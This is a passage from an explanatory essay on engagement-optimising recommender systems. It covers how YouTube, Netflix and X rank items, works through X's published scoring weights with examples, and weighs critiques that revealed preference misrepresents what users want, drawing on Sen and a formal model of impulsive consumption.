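# Engagement-Optimising Recommender Systems and the Reduction of Users to Predicted Preferences

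## What engagement-optimising recommenders are and what critics say they do to people

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for a particular person. When Ruth opens YouTube on her phone, for example, the software chooses a handful of videos from billions to show on her screen, and it chooses a different handful for a neighbour who opens the app at the same moment. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Spotify and Netflix use recommender systems too. Two Netflix executives, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), reported in *The Netflix Recommender System* that recommendations influenced about 80 percent of the hours people streamed on Netflix, and that the rest came from search.

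These systems mostly work by comparing people. For example, Ruth watches a lot of tennis videos. Other people who watched the same videos also watched jazz, so YouTube recommends jazz to Ruth, though she has never played a jazz video. This example comes from YouTube's *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), by Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the system. In *Recommended Selves* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown, drawing on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes the general question as how people like this one engaged with posts like this one.

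Engagement here means the total of clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent that a platform measures and tries to increase. In *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, Stray and Hadfield (2023) say that predictions of these acts largely drive these recommenders. Each recorded act is a behavioural signal, a piece of data about the person. Ruth leaves one when she replays a match point, when she abandons a pundit after four seconds, and when she goes to answer the door with a video still running.

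Advertising explains much of the interest in counting these things. A platform that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer and see more of them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned $50.08 billion of its $51.24 billion in revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). Meta (2026) reported total revenue of $64.6 billion for the same quarter a year later. In its results for the previous quarter, Meta (2026) listed its ability to maintain "engagement levels" next to its reliance on advertising among the risks to its business. Advertising can't be the whole explanation, because Netflix, which built its business on subscriptions, also tracks engagement closely. A member who finds nothing to watch is more likely to leave.

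### Preferences and the person who has them

To put items in order, the software needs a number for each. A preference function is a rule that gives every item a number for a given person, where a higher number means "more wanted". Ruth's might give 0.9 to Wimbledon highlights, 0.4 to jazz and 0.1 to a video about grouting. (A real feed usually gets its number by adding up weighted predictions of several acts.)

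A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does, as when a shopkeeper concludes that Ruth likes a coffee because she buys it every week. If the shopkeeper asks and she names another brand, that is her stated preference. The two can differ on a large scale. Netflix at one point held more than 10 billion star ratings, but it gave more weight to what users watched. Its executive Todd Yellin told Variety that users would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, and then watch the silly films more often.

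Whether it was right to do so depends partly on what one takes a person to be. The critics see a person as someone who evaluates their own desires, endorses some, rejects others and revises them over time. Slow Boring's *The case against Meta* gives an example. Its writer resolves to stop eating random snacks, then sees some chips at a party and decides that just one won't hurt. The writer considers the resolution the authentic preference and the reasoning at the party self-deception. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the chips, a second-order desire. A preference function over snacks represents how much the eater wants chips, but not what the eater thinks of that desire.

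### From star ratings to recorded behaviour

Recommender systems did not begin with behaviour at the centre. In the mid-1990s their makers offered them as help with large catalogues, and for years researchers judged them by how well they predicted ratings. The standard measure was root mean square error: take the gap between predicted and actual stars for each film, square it, average the squares, take the square root. In 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that had cut this error by 10 percent. The anthropologist Nick Seaver tells the story in *Captivating algorithms* (2018), and adds that the company never put the winning algorithm into service. (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that algorithms from the contest were still predicting ratings at Netflix in 2015. Both can be true, since the contest produced more than the winning entry.)

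By then ratings looked less useful. People gave the same item different stars on different days, which limited how well anyone could predict their ratings, and surveys found that past a certain point, more accurate predictions did not make users more satisfied. When Netflix posted DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched one. Now that it streamed films, it had a log of what people played, when and on what device.

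The technical case for using such logs dates from 2008, when Hu, Koren and Volinsky, three researchers at AT&T and Yahoo, published a method for recommending television programmes. Much of the argument in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* is practical: many people won't rate things, many services can't ask them to, and behavioural data is plentiful. The method turns each observation into a preference and a confidence. The preference is 1 if the household watched any of the programme and 0 otherwise. The confidence, in the simplest version, is 1 + 40*r*, where *r* is the number of times the household watched the programme through. Two full viewings give a preference of 1 with confidence 81. No viewing gives a preference of 0 with confidence 1, because someone who never watched a show may never have heard of it. The model then fits a list of numbers to each household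 and another to each programme, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is the predicted preference, so the rule that computes it is literally a preference function.

Hu and colleagues trained the model on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes and had it rank programmes for each household. They checked the rankings against the following week's viewing, leaving out shows the household had already seen. The programmes people watched were on average 8.35 percent of the way down the list, which was better than the 16.46 percent from ranking by popularity alone and the 50 percent expected from a random order.

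The paper is also cautious about inferring preferences from behaviour, since a purchase may be a gift and a viewer may be asleep. Someone may watch a series they quite like every week and a film they love only once, so more viewing need not mean more liking. The results support this: when the researchers treated the amount of viewing as the strength of the preference, the average position worsened to 13.40 percent, compared with 8.56 percent for their own model at the same size. They also gave less weight to programmes that came on after the one the viewer had tuned in for, halving the weight of the third and cutting that of the fifth to almost nothing. They concluded that a recommender should point people to things they would not otherwise have found, rather than predict their future behaviour, but they did not see how to test that without studying users in depth and asking them questions.

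Seaver, who did fieldwork among American developers of music recommenders between 2011 and 2016, found much less of this caution. Developers treated activity logs as "more truthful" than ratings, a habit he traces to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies what people do and sets aside what they report about their minds. They measured satisfaction by retention, assuming that listeners who kept coming back were satisfied. One chief scientist, whom Seaver calls Mike, said that his job was to make sure the music was awesome, and also said of new listeners, "I'm just trying to get you hooked." Seaver thinks that equating satisfaction with retention eased a tension between engineers who wanted to help users and business people who wanted to keep them. His interviews are good evidence of how these people thought, but they can't establish that the engineers were wrong about their listeners.

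YouTube changed the basis of its recommendations in 2012. Until then it had recommended videos largely by clicks, which YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared to suggesting a television show because many people had flipped past it. The company switched to time watched, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube said it made the change because people who watch more are "happier with the content they've found", and added that more watching also means more revenue for its partners. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find both explanations in the literature, one about quality and one about money, and note that they don't exclude each other. The drop in views doesn't help to choose between them, because watch time rose as views fell, and long sessions sell advertisements.

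Platforms still collect stated preferences. Goodrow admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now surveys some viewers, counts only what they rate four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that the company describes these surveys as a way of learning how viewers feel as well as what they do. Netflix, by contrast, dropped its star ratings. Its *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* announced a thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which had tripled the number of ratings in tests, and a match percentage computed solely from each member's viewing habits and behaviour.

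### Four complaints

Critics of all this tend to make four complaints together. They need separating, because what would settle one often has no bearing on another.

One complaint is that describing a person as a function from items to numbers leaves out something essential to being someone. Better prediction would not answer this, because even if the software could forecast everything Ruth will watch next year, a critic could still say that the forecast omits her judgement of her own viewing. Assessing the complaint requires philosophical argument about what a self is and whether a richer function, with entries for Ruth's opinions of her own habits, would still miss it. A defender may reply that every model leaves things out and that nobody needs a theory of persons to sort videos, in which case the critic must explain why this omission matters.

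Whether behaviour is good evidence of preference is a more empirical question. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping on the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hate-watched it, or been distracted by his spouse talking to him. The log would be the same in every case. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to economics in the 1970s. Researchers can test how serious the problem is by comparing behavioural signals with survey answers, or with what people choose when they have more control. But what people say they like is also hard to interpret. People who give five stars to documentaries they seldom watch may be reporting what they value, or flattering themselves.

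Even if the inference were perfect and Ruth got exactly what she wanted, a critic could still deny that this benefits her or treats her with respect. YouTube accepts a version of this point. Goodrow writes that someone may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company still does not want to recommend them. Experiments can help show whether people benefit by comparing the mood or well-being of those who use a feed and those who don't, although choosing what to measure already requires a view of what is good for someone. Experiments are little help in judging respect, because a flatterer can give people just what they want and still treat them with contempt, which a survey of their satisfaction would not detect.

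The remaining complaint is that optimising for engagement changes or narrows what people want, as in the popular worry about "filter bubbles". Testing this causal claim requires comparisons over time, ideally between people whom researchers randomly assign to different feeds. Logs alone are not enough. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) explains that it is hard to tell which acts come from a person's true preferences and which from the recommendations. If Ruth sees jazz on her screen all through May and is playing it daily by June, she may have discovered a taste she already had, acquired a new one, or been shown little else. A change in what people want is also not always a loss. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting to her.

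Brown argues that recommenders push people away from the desires they endorse because recommenders rely on behaviour and nobody can infer second-order desires from behaviour, but this conclusion doesn't follow from those premises alone. A feed that shuffled its videos at random would also take no account of Ruth's second-order desires, yet it would not push her in any particular direction. Brown needs separate evidence that the videos that get the most clicks and watch time are disproportionately ones people would disown. Such evidence may well exist.

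Two of the complaints are in tension. If Ruth's viewing log is poor evidence of what she wants, a change in the log is also poor evidence that her wants have changed. A critic who makes both complaints needs another way to measure her wants.

### Where defenders start

Defenders begin with the size of the catalogue. Goodrow asks readers to imagine finding their way around a massive library without librarians. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that a typical Netflix member loses interest after perhaps 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. Some method has to select those titles, and cruder methods have their own drawbacks. YouTube's early system ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, so someone who mostly watched cooking might get sport and music, and not many people watched what it offered. Personal ranking can also widen the range of titles people see.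 By Netflix's own measure, it spread viewing over roughly four times as many titles as ranking by popularity would. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge that random suggestions might spread it further still, but members also play far more of what personal ranking shows them.

People also come back to these services, which is some evidence that they value them. "People's time is precious to them", Goodrow says in Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on Why Views Are a Bad Metric*, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, YouTube must be giving them more value. Netflix credits years of work on personalisation with cutting its monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points. A critic who distrusts clicks has some reason to distrust return visits too, since both are behaviour. But people can think over whether to keep paying for a subscription each month in a way they rarely think over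 twelve seconds of video. Netflix's cancellation figures are therefore a better guide to what its members want than Goodrow's hours are to what YouTube's viewers want, since most of those viewers don't pay.

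## How a feed scores a post for one person

The simplest preference function in common use is the one at the end of Hu and colleagues' television model, which multiplies a person's list of numbers by an item's, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Such a list is called a vector. With *p* for Ruth's vector and *q* for the item's, the rule is:

r = p·q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Much of the work behind the Netflix contest used the same rule, as AI Engineer's *Recommendation systems* recounts.

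Vectors of two numbers are enough to show how the scoring works. Suppose Ruth's vector is (0.8, 0.5). Wimbledon highlights have the vector (1.0, 0.2), so they score 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. A jazz video at (0, 0.8) scores 0.4, and a grouting video at (0.25, −0.2) scores 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

Nobody chooses what the two numbers in each vector mean. Training starts with random vectors, compares each product with what the person did, and adjusts both vectors to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times for everyone in the log. One number may end up roughly tracking sport, or it may not match anything people have a word for. People who watched the same things end up with similar vectors, so the feed can show Ruth jazz that people with similar histories watched.

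Now suppose her shower leaks and she spends an evening watching videos about grouting. Training moves her vector towards the grouting video's, say to (1.05, 0.3). Her score for grouting doubles to 0.2 and her score for jazz falls from 0.4 to 0.24, though she likes jazz as much as before. This happens partly because only two numbers represent all her tastes. Real systems use many more; a small demonstration model that X released uses 256. But more numbers wouldn't show that her shower leaked, because the log records which videos she played but not why.

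### What X has published

In large feeds, this multiplication is one step in a longer process. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced the process together from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same stages across platforms. Automatic filters remove forbidden items. A method that needs little computation picks perhaps 500 candidates from what may be millions, a model that needs more computation scores them, and a last step adjusts the order. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* likewise describes a relevance score for about 500 posts, followed by a rule that keeps several videos from appearing in a row.

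X, formerly Twitter, has published far more detail than its competitors. In 2023 it released part of its ranking code, with weights that made a reply worth 27 retweets. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released the code of a new system on 20 January 2026 and that its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that the company withheld the weights this time "for security reasons". X added them on 13 August 2026 and has changed several since.

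X's 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, therefore seems to have drawn too sharp a contrast when he told Engadget that the 2023 version ranked posts by how many likes and replies they had, and the new one by how likely a given user is to like or reply. The bigger change is in how X makes the predictions. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that accompanies the code, explains that engineers removed every hand-built feature and most of their rules of thumb, and now rely on a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from Musk's Grok.

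Outsiders still can't run the system as X does. According to an anonymous guide, *What's missing*, the August release left out the trained model's parameters and the method for building each person's history. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the probability that Ruth will reply to a post, although they can see how X uses it.

### From the log to a shortlist

When Ruth opens the For You feed, X fetches her recent activity (likes, replies, shares and so on), the accounts she follows, and some other facts about her. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, notes that X combines this history with a learned vector that persists between visits. X's representation of Ruth is therefore less rigid than the single *p* above, since her recent history will soon change if she stops watching grouting videos.

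A user's history is a list of actions. If Ruth replies "thank you, this helped" to one post and "you should be ashamed" to another, the history records both only as replies. It also wouldn't show whether she wrote the second while waiting for bad news from a hospital.

The software then gathers candidates. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts Ruth follows. Another, Phoenix, uses the old multiplication method to search for posts from accounts she doesn't follow. One network turns Ruth and her history into a vector, another turns each post into a vector, and Phoenix selects the posts whose vectors give the largest products with hers. A few thousand posts enter the pool on a typical request, according to JOPR, and 35 reach the screen.

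Filters remove duplicates, posts Ruth has already seen, posts by people she has blocked and posts containing words she has muted. Blocks and mutes are stated preferences, and they work as vetoes. The filters remove a post with a muted word before it gets a score.

A post that the search misses doesn't get a score either, however good the later model might be at recognising that Ruth would love it. A retired umpire's account of a famous bad call won't reach her if nobody resembling her has come across it. (X does have a rule that gives obscure posts a chance, described below.)

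### Predicting what Ruth will do

For each remaining post, the transformer estimates the probability that Ruth will take each of many actions. xAI's guide lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, opening the author's profile, pressing "not interested", blocking and reporting. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August code, including some that aren't probabilities, such as how many seconds she will spend looking at the post.

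Engineers train such models on past engagement and judge them by how accurately they predict it, as Thorburn and colleagues explain. A perfect model of this kind would correctly predict each time Ruth replied to a post. It need not distinguish the replies she was glad to write from the ones she later regretted, because predicting either kind correctly counts equally towards its accuracy. Her regret can affect a post's score only if she acts on it in a way that X records, such as muting the author.

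Elon Musk said in October 2026 that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing an article is probably better evidence of interest than opening it, though people also finish things they wish they hadn't started.

The model scores each post without reference to the others, so the scores can be reused. X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes so that a quick refresh can draw on the same pool. The prediction for an angry post is also the same whether or not Ruth is about to see five others like it, so any correction for repetition has to come after scoring.

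### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In xAI's notation:

Final score = Σ (weight × P(act))

Here P(act) is the probability that this viewer will perform the act, and Σ means "add up over all the acts". The August weights included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, 0.004 for each second of viewing, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) has a fuller table, and JOPR's reading of the code gives the same values for these weights.

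The formula for Ruth's score doesn't contain the number of likes or reports a post has received. Other people's likes and reports affect her score only indirectly, for example by changing what the model learns to predict about her. People soon misread the formula by dividing 234 by 0.5 and announcing that one report cancels 468 likes.

X added an explanation to the code on 14 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported its main point, which is that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. Suppose Ruth has a 0.1 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it. The possible like adds 0.05 to the post's score, and the possible report subtracts 0.0234. Although the weight on a report is hundreds of times larger than the weight on a like, the possible report cancels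 less than half of what the possible like adds.

The weights of 20 for copying a link and 0.5 for a like can't show how much more X values one than the other. According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect how common an act is as well as how much X values it, and copying a link is rare. The title of Antipov's article, which means "Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like", can therefore mislead readers in a similar way. The weights aren't a scale of effort either, although a like takes one tap and a reply takes a sentence. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) arranges behavioural signals from impulsive to deliberative, but an act can take effort without being deliberative, such as typing a long reply in anger.

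### An essay and a taunt

Suppose two posts are competing for a place in Ruth's feed. One is a careful essay on why clay courts slow the ball, and the other is a taunt aimed at fans of her favourite player. The example below uses invented probabilities and X's weights from August, and it leaves out the other actions.

| Predicted act | Weight | Essay: prediction | Essay: points | Taunt: prediction | Taunt: points |
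|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | +0.050 | 0.04 | +0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | +0.025 | 0.08 | +0.400 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.002 | +0.040 | 0.004 | +0.080 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 60 | +0.240 | 20 | +0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.086 | 0.004 | −0.173 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| **Score** | | | **0.27** | | **0.36** |

The taunt wins. Ruth is less than half as likely to like it, twice as likely to press "not interested" and twenty times as likely to report it, and she would spend a third as long looking at it. All of that is in the sum, and an 8 percent chance that she will answer back outweighs it. Without the reply term the taunt would score −0.04. (JOPR warns against treating the weight on seconds as a literal exchange rate, because X may rescale predicted viewing time before using it, so the essay's 0.24 is the shakiest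 number in the table.)

The example shows the difference between attention and approval. A like usually expresses some approval, but a reply shows only that Ruth responded to the post, and she may copy a link to mock the post with a friend. X turns all these acts into points and adds them up, so 0.36 points from a post she argues with count the same as 0.36 from a post she enjoys.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on 18 August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the "largest contributor" to people seeing ragebait, and that the company had known angry replies were having this effect. He was responding to a study of X's feed, which Engadget covered in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. According to a Stanford summary, the study found that the feed "mistakes outrage for interest".

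X's remedy was to give replies more weight when the post comes from a friend. Bier called this a 15-fold boost. By JOPR's reading of the code, X instead adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, for a total of 20. The boost applies to original posts by people whom Ruth follows and who follow her back. X also multiplies the score of any post from an account she doesn't follow by 0.75. If a friend wrote the essay and a stranger wrote the taunt, the remedy works, because the essay now scores 0.34 and the taunt 0.27.

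If a friend wrote the taunt, however, it scores 1.56. The boost changes whose posts benefit from Ruth's replies, but it doesn't distinguish the replies she enjoys writing from the ones she writes in anger. The change may still be sensible, since friends presumably taunt each other less than strangers do, or at least more affectionately. Bier said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, though Engadget's reporter hadn't noticed a decline.

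### What X changed by December

X has kept adjusting the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an account of the code in early December 2026, X user Peter Mick traces the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72. The first two changes each made the penalty exactly 10 percent larger, which looks more like a manual adjustment than a new measurement of how much people mind irrelevant posts.

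The penalty for a predicted "not interested" fell slightly relative to the weight on a like, from 86 times that weight in August to 79 times in December. Mick presents the latest increase as making the penalty larger, which is true in points, but the weight on a like rose faster, from 0.5 to 0.708.

With these two new weights and August's figures for everything else, the essay scores 0.26 and the taunt 0.32. The taunt still ranks higher, though by less than before. To reverse the order by changing only the "not interested" weight, X would have to set it to about −84. Bookmarking a post adds nothing to its score, although it is about as close as Ruth can come to telling X that she wants to return to it.

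Mick also describes a change that addresses the problem more directly. X now labels posts that push people to reply, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies "are not counted" in ranking them. Mick couldn't confirm that the change was live, because the last switch isn't in the public code. If the taunt were labelled, its score would drop to −0.08 and the essay would easily outrank it.

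The label might not be attached, though. "Reply if you agree" openly asks for replies, but a taunt can provoke hundreds of them without asking for any. Still, the label shows that a platform can treat some replies as worthless by judging the post, without knowing anything about Ruth's reasons.

### Changing the order after the sum

After the sum, X makes several adjustments, which JOPR describes in order. A post whose negative terms outweigh its positive ones drops below all the others. X can move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to learn how people react to it. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score, a third about 44 percent, and so on down to a floor of 25 percent. X then lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

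Finally, a selection method called a determinantal point process trades high scores against similarity, so that near-duplicates don't crowd the top of the feed. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the trade, with 1 meaning that only the score matters, and X has it at 0.65. (Advertising can then disturb the order again, because X moves ordinary posts around to keep advertisements next to suitable company.)

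These rules restore some of what the separate scores leave out. Each taunt is scored without regard to the others, but the diversity step compares them by author and measured similarity. Six taunts by six people about six different sports might therefore pass as a varied feed, and Ruth might still put down her phone feeling that everyone had been shouting at her.

### Quality terms and surveys

Defenders of these systems can fairly object that a sum of predicted acts is a caricature. Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", and they illustrate the point with a sample formula, which Brown reprints:

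Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

Dwell time is the time someone spends looking at an item. The last three terms estimate what kind of item it is, and they can greatly affect the score. A 3 percent chance of being clickbait lowers a post's score by 0.3 points, as much as a 10 percent chance of a comment raises it.

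The numbers are made up for illustration, but they can be used to score Ruth's two posts if copying the link counts as sharing and the quality terms are left at zero. With dwell time in minutes, the essay scores 4.1 and the taunt 1.7. With dwell time in hours, the essay scores 0.20 and the taunt 0.34. The predictions about Ruth are the same in both calculations, and only the amount that a minute of her time adds to the score is different.

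The ranking score gives every post a number for Ruth, as a preference function would, but it was never purely an estimate of what she wants. This complicates the complaint that a feed reduces her to a preference function. Thorburn and colleagues describe the score as some combination of value to the user, to whoever made the item, to the platform and to society. Companies may choose weights to raise an overall measure such as retention, and they revise them when the product changes. If a redesign makes the like button bigger, for example, more people press it and a like means less. A defender can say that the score should reflect more than Ruth's wants, because no single person's wants should settle what a public platform promotes. A critic can answer that the score still determines what Ruth sees in a feed labelled "For You".

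The quality terms bring back a judgement about the post, but not Ruth's own. A clickbait score is an estimate about the headline and would be the same for her neighbour. It may partly stand in for regret, because people tend to regret opening clickbait. But it can't identify a good post that is bad for Ruth in particular, such as an excellent tennis analysis that keeps her up until 2 a.m.

Surveys come closer because they let people judge what they saw. YouTube surveys viewers about videos, but for most viewers it estimates valued watchtime from other people's answers. X occasionally shows a survey in the twelfth place in the feed, but Foreground Digital's table of the August weights doesn't include survey answers.

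Suppose Ruth answers that she would rather not see taunts. In a weighted sum, her answer is only one term, and a high enough predicted chance that she will reply to a post can outweigh it. But if she mutes the word "crybaby", posts containing it stay hidden whatever the feed predicts about her.

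## Why a click is weak evidence of a preference

For each post, X adds up the actions Ruth is likely to take, and it puts the posts with the highest totals near the top of her feed. This serves her only if what she does is a good guide to what she wants. Economists developed a strict version of that assumption decades before feeds existed, and most of the problems they found with it also apply to feeds.

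### Preference as a summary of choices

Economists used to explain choices by preferences, so they would say Ruth buys tea because she expects to enjoy it more than coffee. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the aim was to stop referring to mental states at all. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in this approach, called revealed-preference theory, a preference ordering is only a formal way of representing choices. The theory requires only that people choose consistently. If Ruth takes tea when she could have had coffee, she shouldn't take coffee on another day when she could have had tea.

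Some theorists hold this view in its purest form. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom the legal scholar Roy Kreitner quotes in *Anti-preferences* (2021), writes that when Pandora, an imaginary chooser, chooses *b*, her choice is the reason economists say she prefers it. Her preference therefore can't explain her choice, and the theory only uses people's choices in some situations to predict their choices in others.

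That is a fair description of a recommender. Someone who understands a feed this way makes no claim about Ruth's mind, so the objection that the feed is wrong about her mind doesn't apply. But they can't then defend the feed by saying that it gives people what they want, because if "want" only means "would click", that defence is circular.

People who build recommenders usually mean something less strict. Facebook researchers Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) write in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* that people give the system "hints" about their preferences when they watch a video or like a post. Such hints are evidence that can mislead. The philosophers Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, call the field's traditional task of finding the best items for a user "conceptually close to revealed preference".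 Two writers trained in economics, Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, spell out the reasoning they see behind YouTube's use of watch time: if a user spends time watching, she wants to spend it that way, and what she wants is what's best for her. Either inference could fail without the other.

The assumption has been useful in economics. Richard Blundell, in a lecture for the research institute IFS, defends revealed preference as a way to test whether people choose consistently and to tightly limit the range of responses to expect when prices or taxes change. But a shopper's receipts include prices, so an economist can work out what else the shopper could have bought for the same money. A feed has no prices. Its log can record what the software showed Ruth, but not whether she noticed the alternatives.

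### Sen's objections

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, accepted that behaviour is a major source of information about preferences but objected to treating it as the only one. One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent because they think it wrong to betray a partner, an observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that they like staying silent, even though each would like to go home sooner.

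Manners cause the same difficulty. In another of Sen's examples, a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. If these choices reveal preferences, the guest prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing, which breaks the consistency rule. Yet the choices make sense to anyone who knows about table manners. Ruth similarly clicks "like" on all her cousin's holiday photographs because her cousin checks.

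Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguished two ways in which people act for others. You act from sympathy if the news that someone is being tortured makes you ill and you try to stop it, and you will feel better if you succeed. If the news leaves you feeling no worse but you act anyway because you think torture is wrong, you act from commitment. People sometimes act from commitment knowing that they will be worse off. Economists nevertheless gave each person a single preference ordering and expected it to represent the person's interests, welfare, moral judgements and actual choices. Sen thought one ordering couldn't do all this, and wanted a richer structure that included rankings of rankings.

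### Six descriptions of twelve seconds

Brown's twelve-second view illustrates how Sen's point applies to a feed. Brown gives six explanations in all for why he skipped one video and stopped on the next, and they call for different responses.

| What happened | What he would want next |
|---|---|
| He generally enjoys videos like this one | More of them |
| It was eye-catching, and he has no preference between it and the one he skipped | Either kind |
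| It was eye-catching, but he thinks such videos a waste of time | Videos like the one he skipped |
| It was eye-catching, but he thinks both kinds a waste of time | A third kind |
| His spouse was talking to him | Nothing follows |
| He hate-watched it | No more of them |

The feed will probably respond by showing him more such videos, which is clearly right only in the first case. Brown adds that a few seconds of viewing barely count as a decision. If a flashy video catches a viewer's eye, he hasn't chosen it over anything. Brown therefore doubts that there was a choice, which is a different complaint from Sen's doubt that choices reveal preferences.

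Brown concludes that software relying only on behavioural signals can't tell the six cases apart. That is right for a single view, but a feed records thousands, and how much they reveal together depends on why the individual ones mislead. Suppose Ruth lingers on 60 percent of videos of the kinds she would like more of and on 40 percent of other videos (both figures are invented). If the probability that she wants more of a certain kind starts at 50 percent, seeing her linger once is weak evidence, raising it only to 60 percent. Ten such views would raise it to 98 percent if each were independent of the rest.

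Interruptions by a spouse are largely unrelated to what is on the screen, so their effects mostly average out over ten views. The effects of eye-catching openings don't average out in this way. If someone starts every video with a scream, Ruth may linger on all ten for that reason, and the tenth view adds almost no evidence to the first. More data reduces random error in the log, but it leaves systematic error in place and makes the software's estimate look more certain than it should.

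There is some reason to expect clicks to misrepresent preferences systematically. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, the computer scientist Kristina Lerman (2026) argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more consistent from person to person, so software can predict them more easily and optimisation comes to favour them. She bases this argument on psychology rather than on measurements inside a feed. The frequency of quick reactions matters more here than their predictability, because a post's ranking score rises when a reaction is likely. A confident prediction that a user will ignore the post doesn't raise its score.

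### Chips, salad and a user with two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turned the worry about impulsive behaviour into a mathematical model. They begin with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The guest eats those too and goes home wishing the host had moved the bowl. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad instead, the same conclusion about salad would probably have been right.

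In the model, each user has an impulsive part, system 1, and a part that thinks ahead, system 2. The user goes through items one at a time, and four quantities describe the session:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in that time, such as sleep.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is interested in another. The paper's term for this is span.
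- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. The paper's term is moreishness.

While system 2 is interested, the user consumes 1/(1−*q*) items on average and gains *v̄* − *W* from each. After that the user has had enough, but can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, and each gives system 2 nothing and costs *W*. Expected time on the platform (T, counted in items) and expected utility (S) are therefore:

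E[T] = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

E[S] = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

System 2 foresees all this. If E[S] would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose Ruth's alternative to scrolling is worth 1 per item, so *W* = 1. The table applies the formulas to five feeds with invented settings.

| Feed | *v̄* | *q* | *p* | Items, E[T] | Utility, E[S] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
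| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 2 | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

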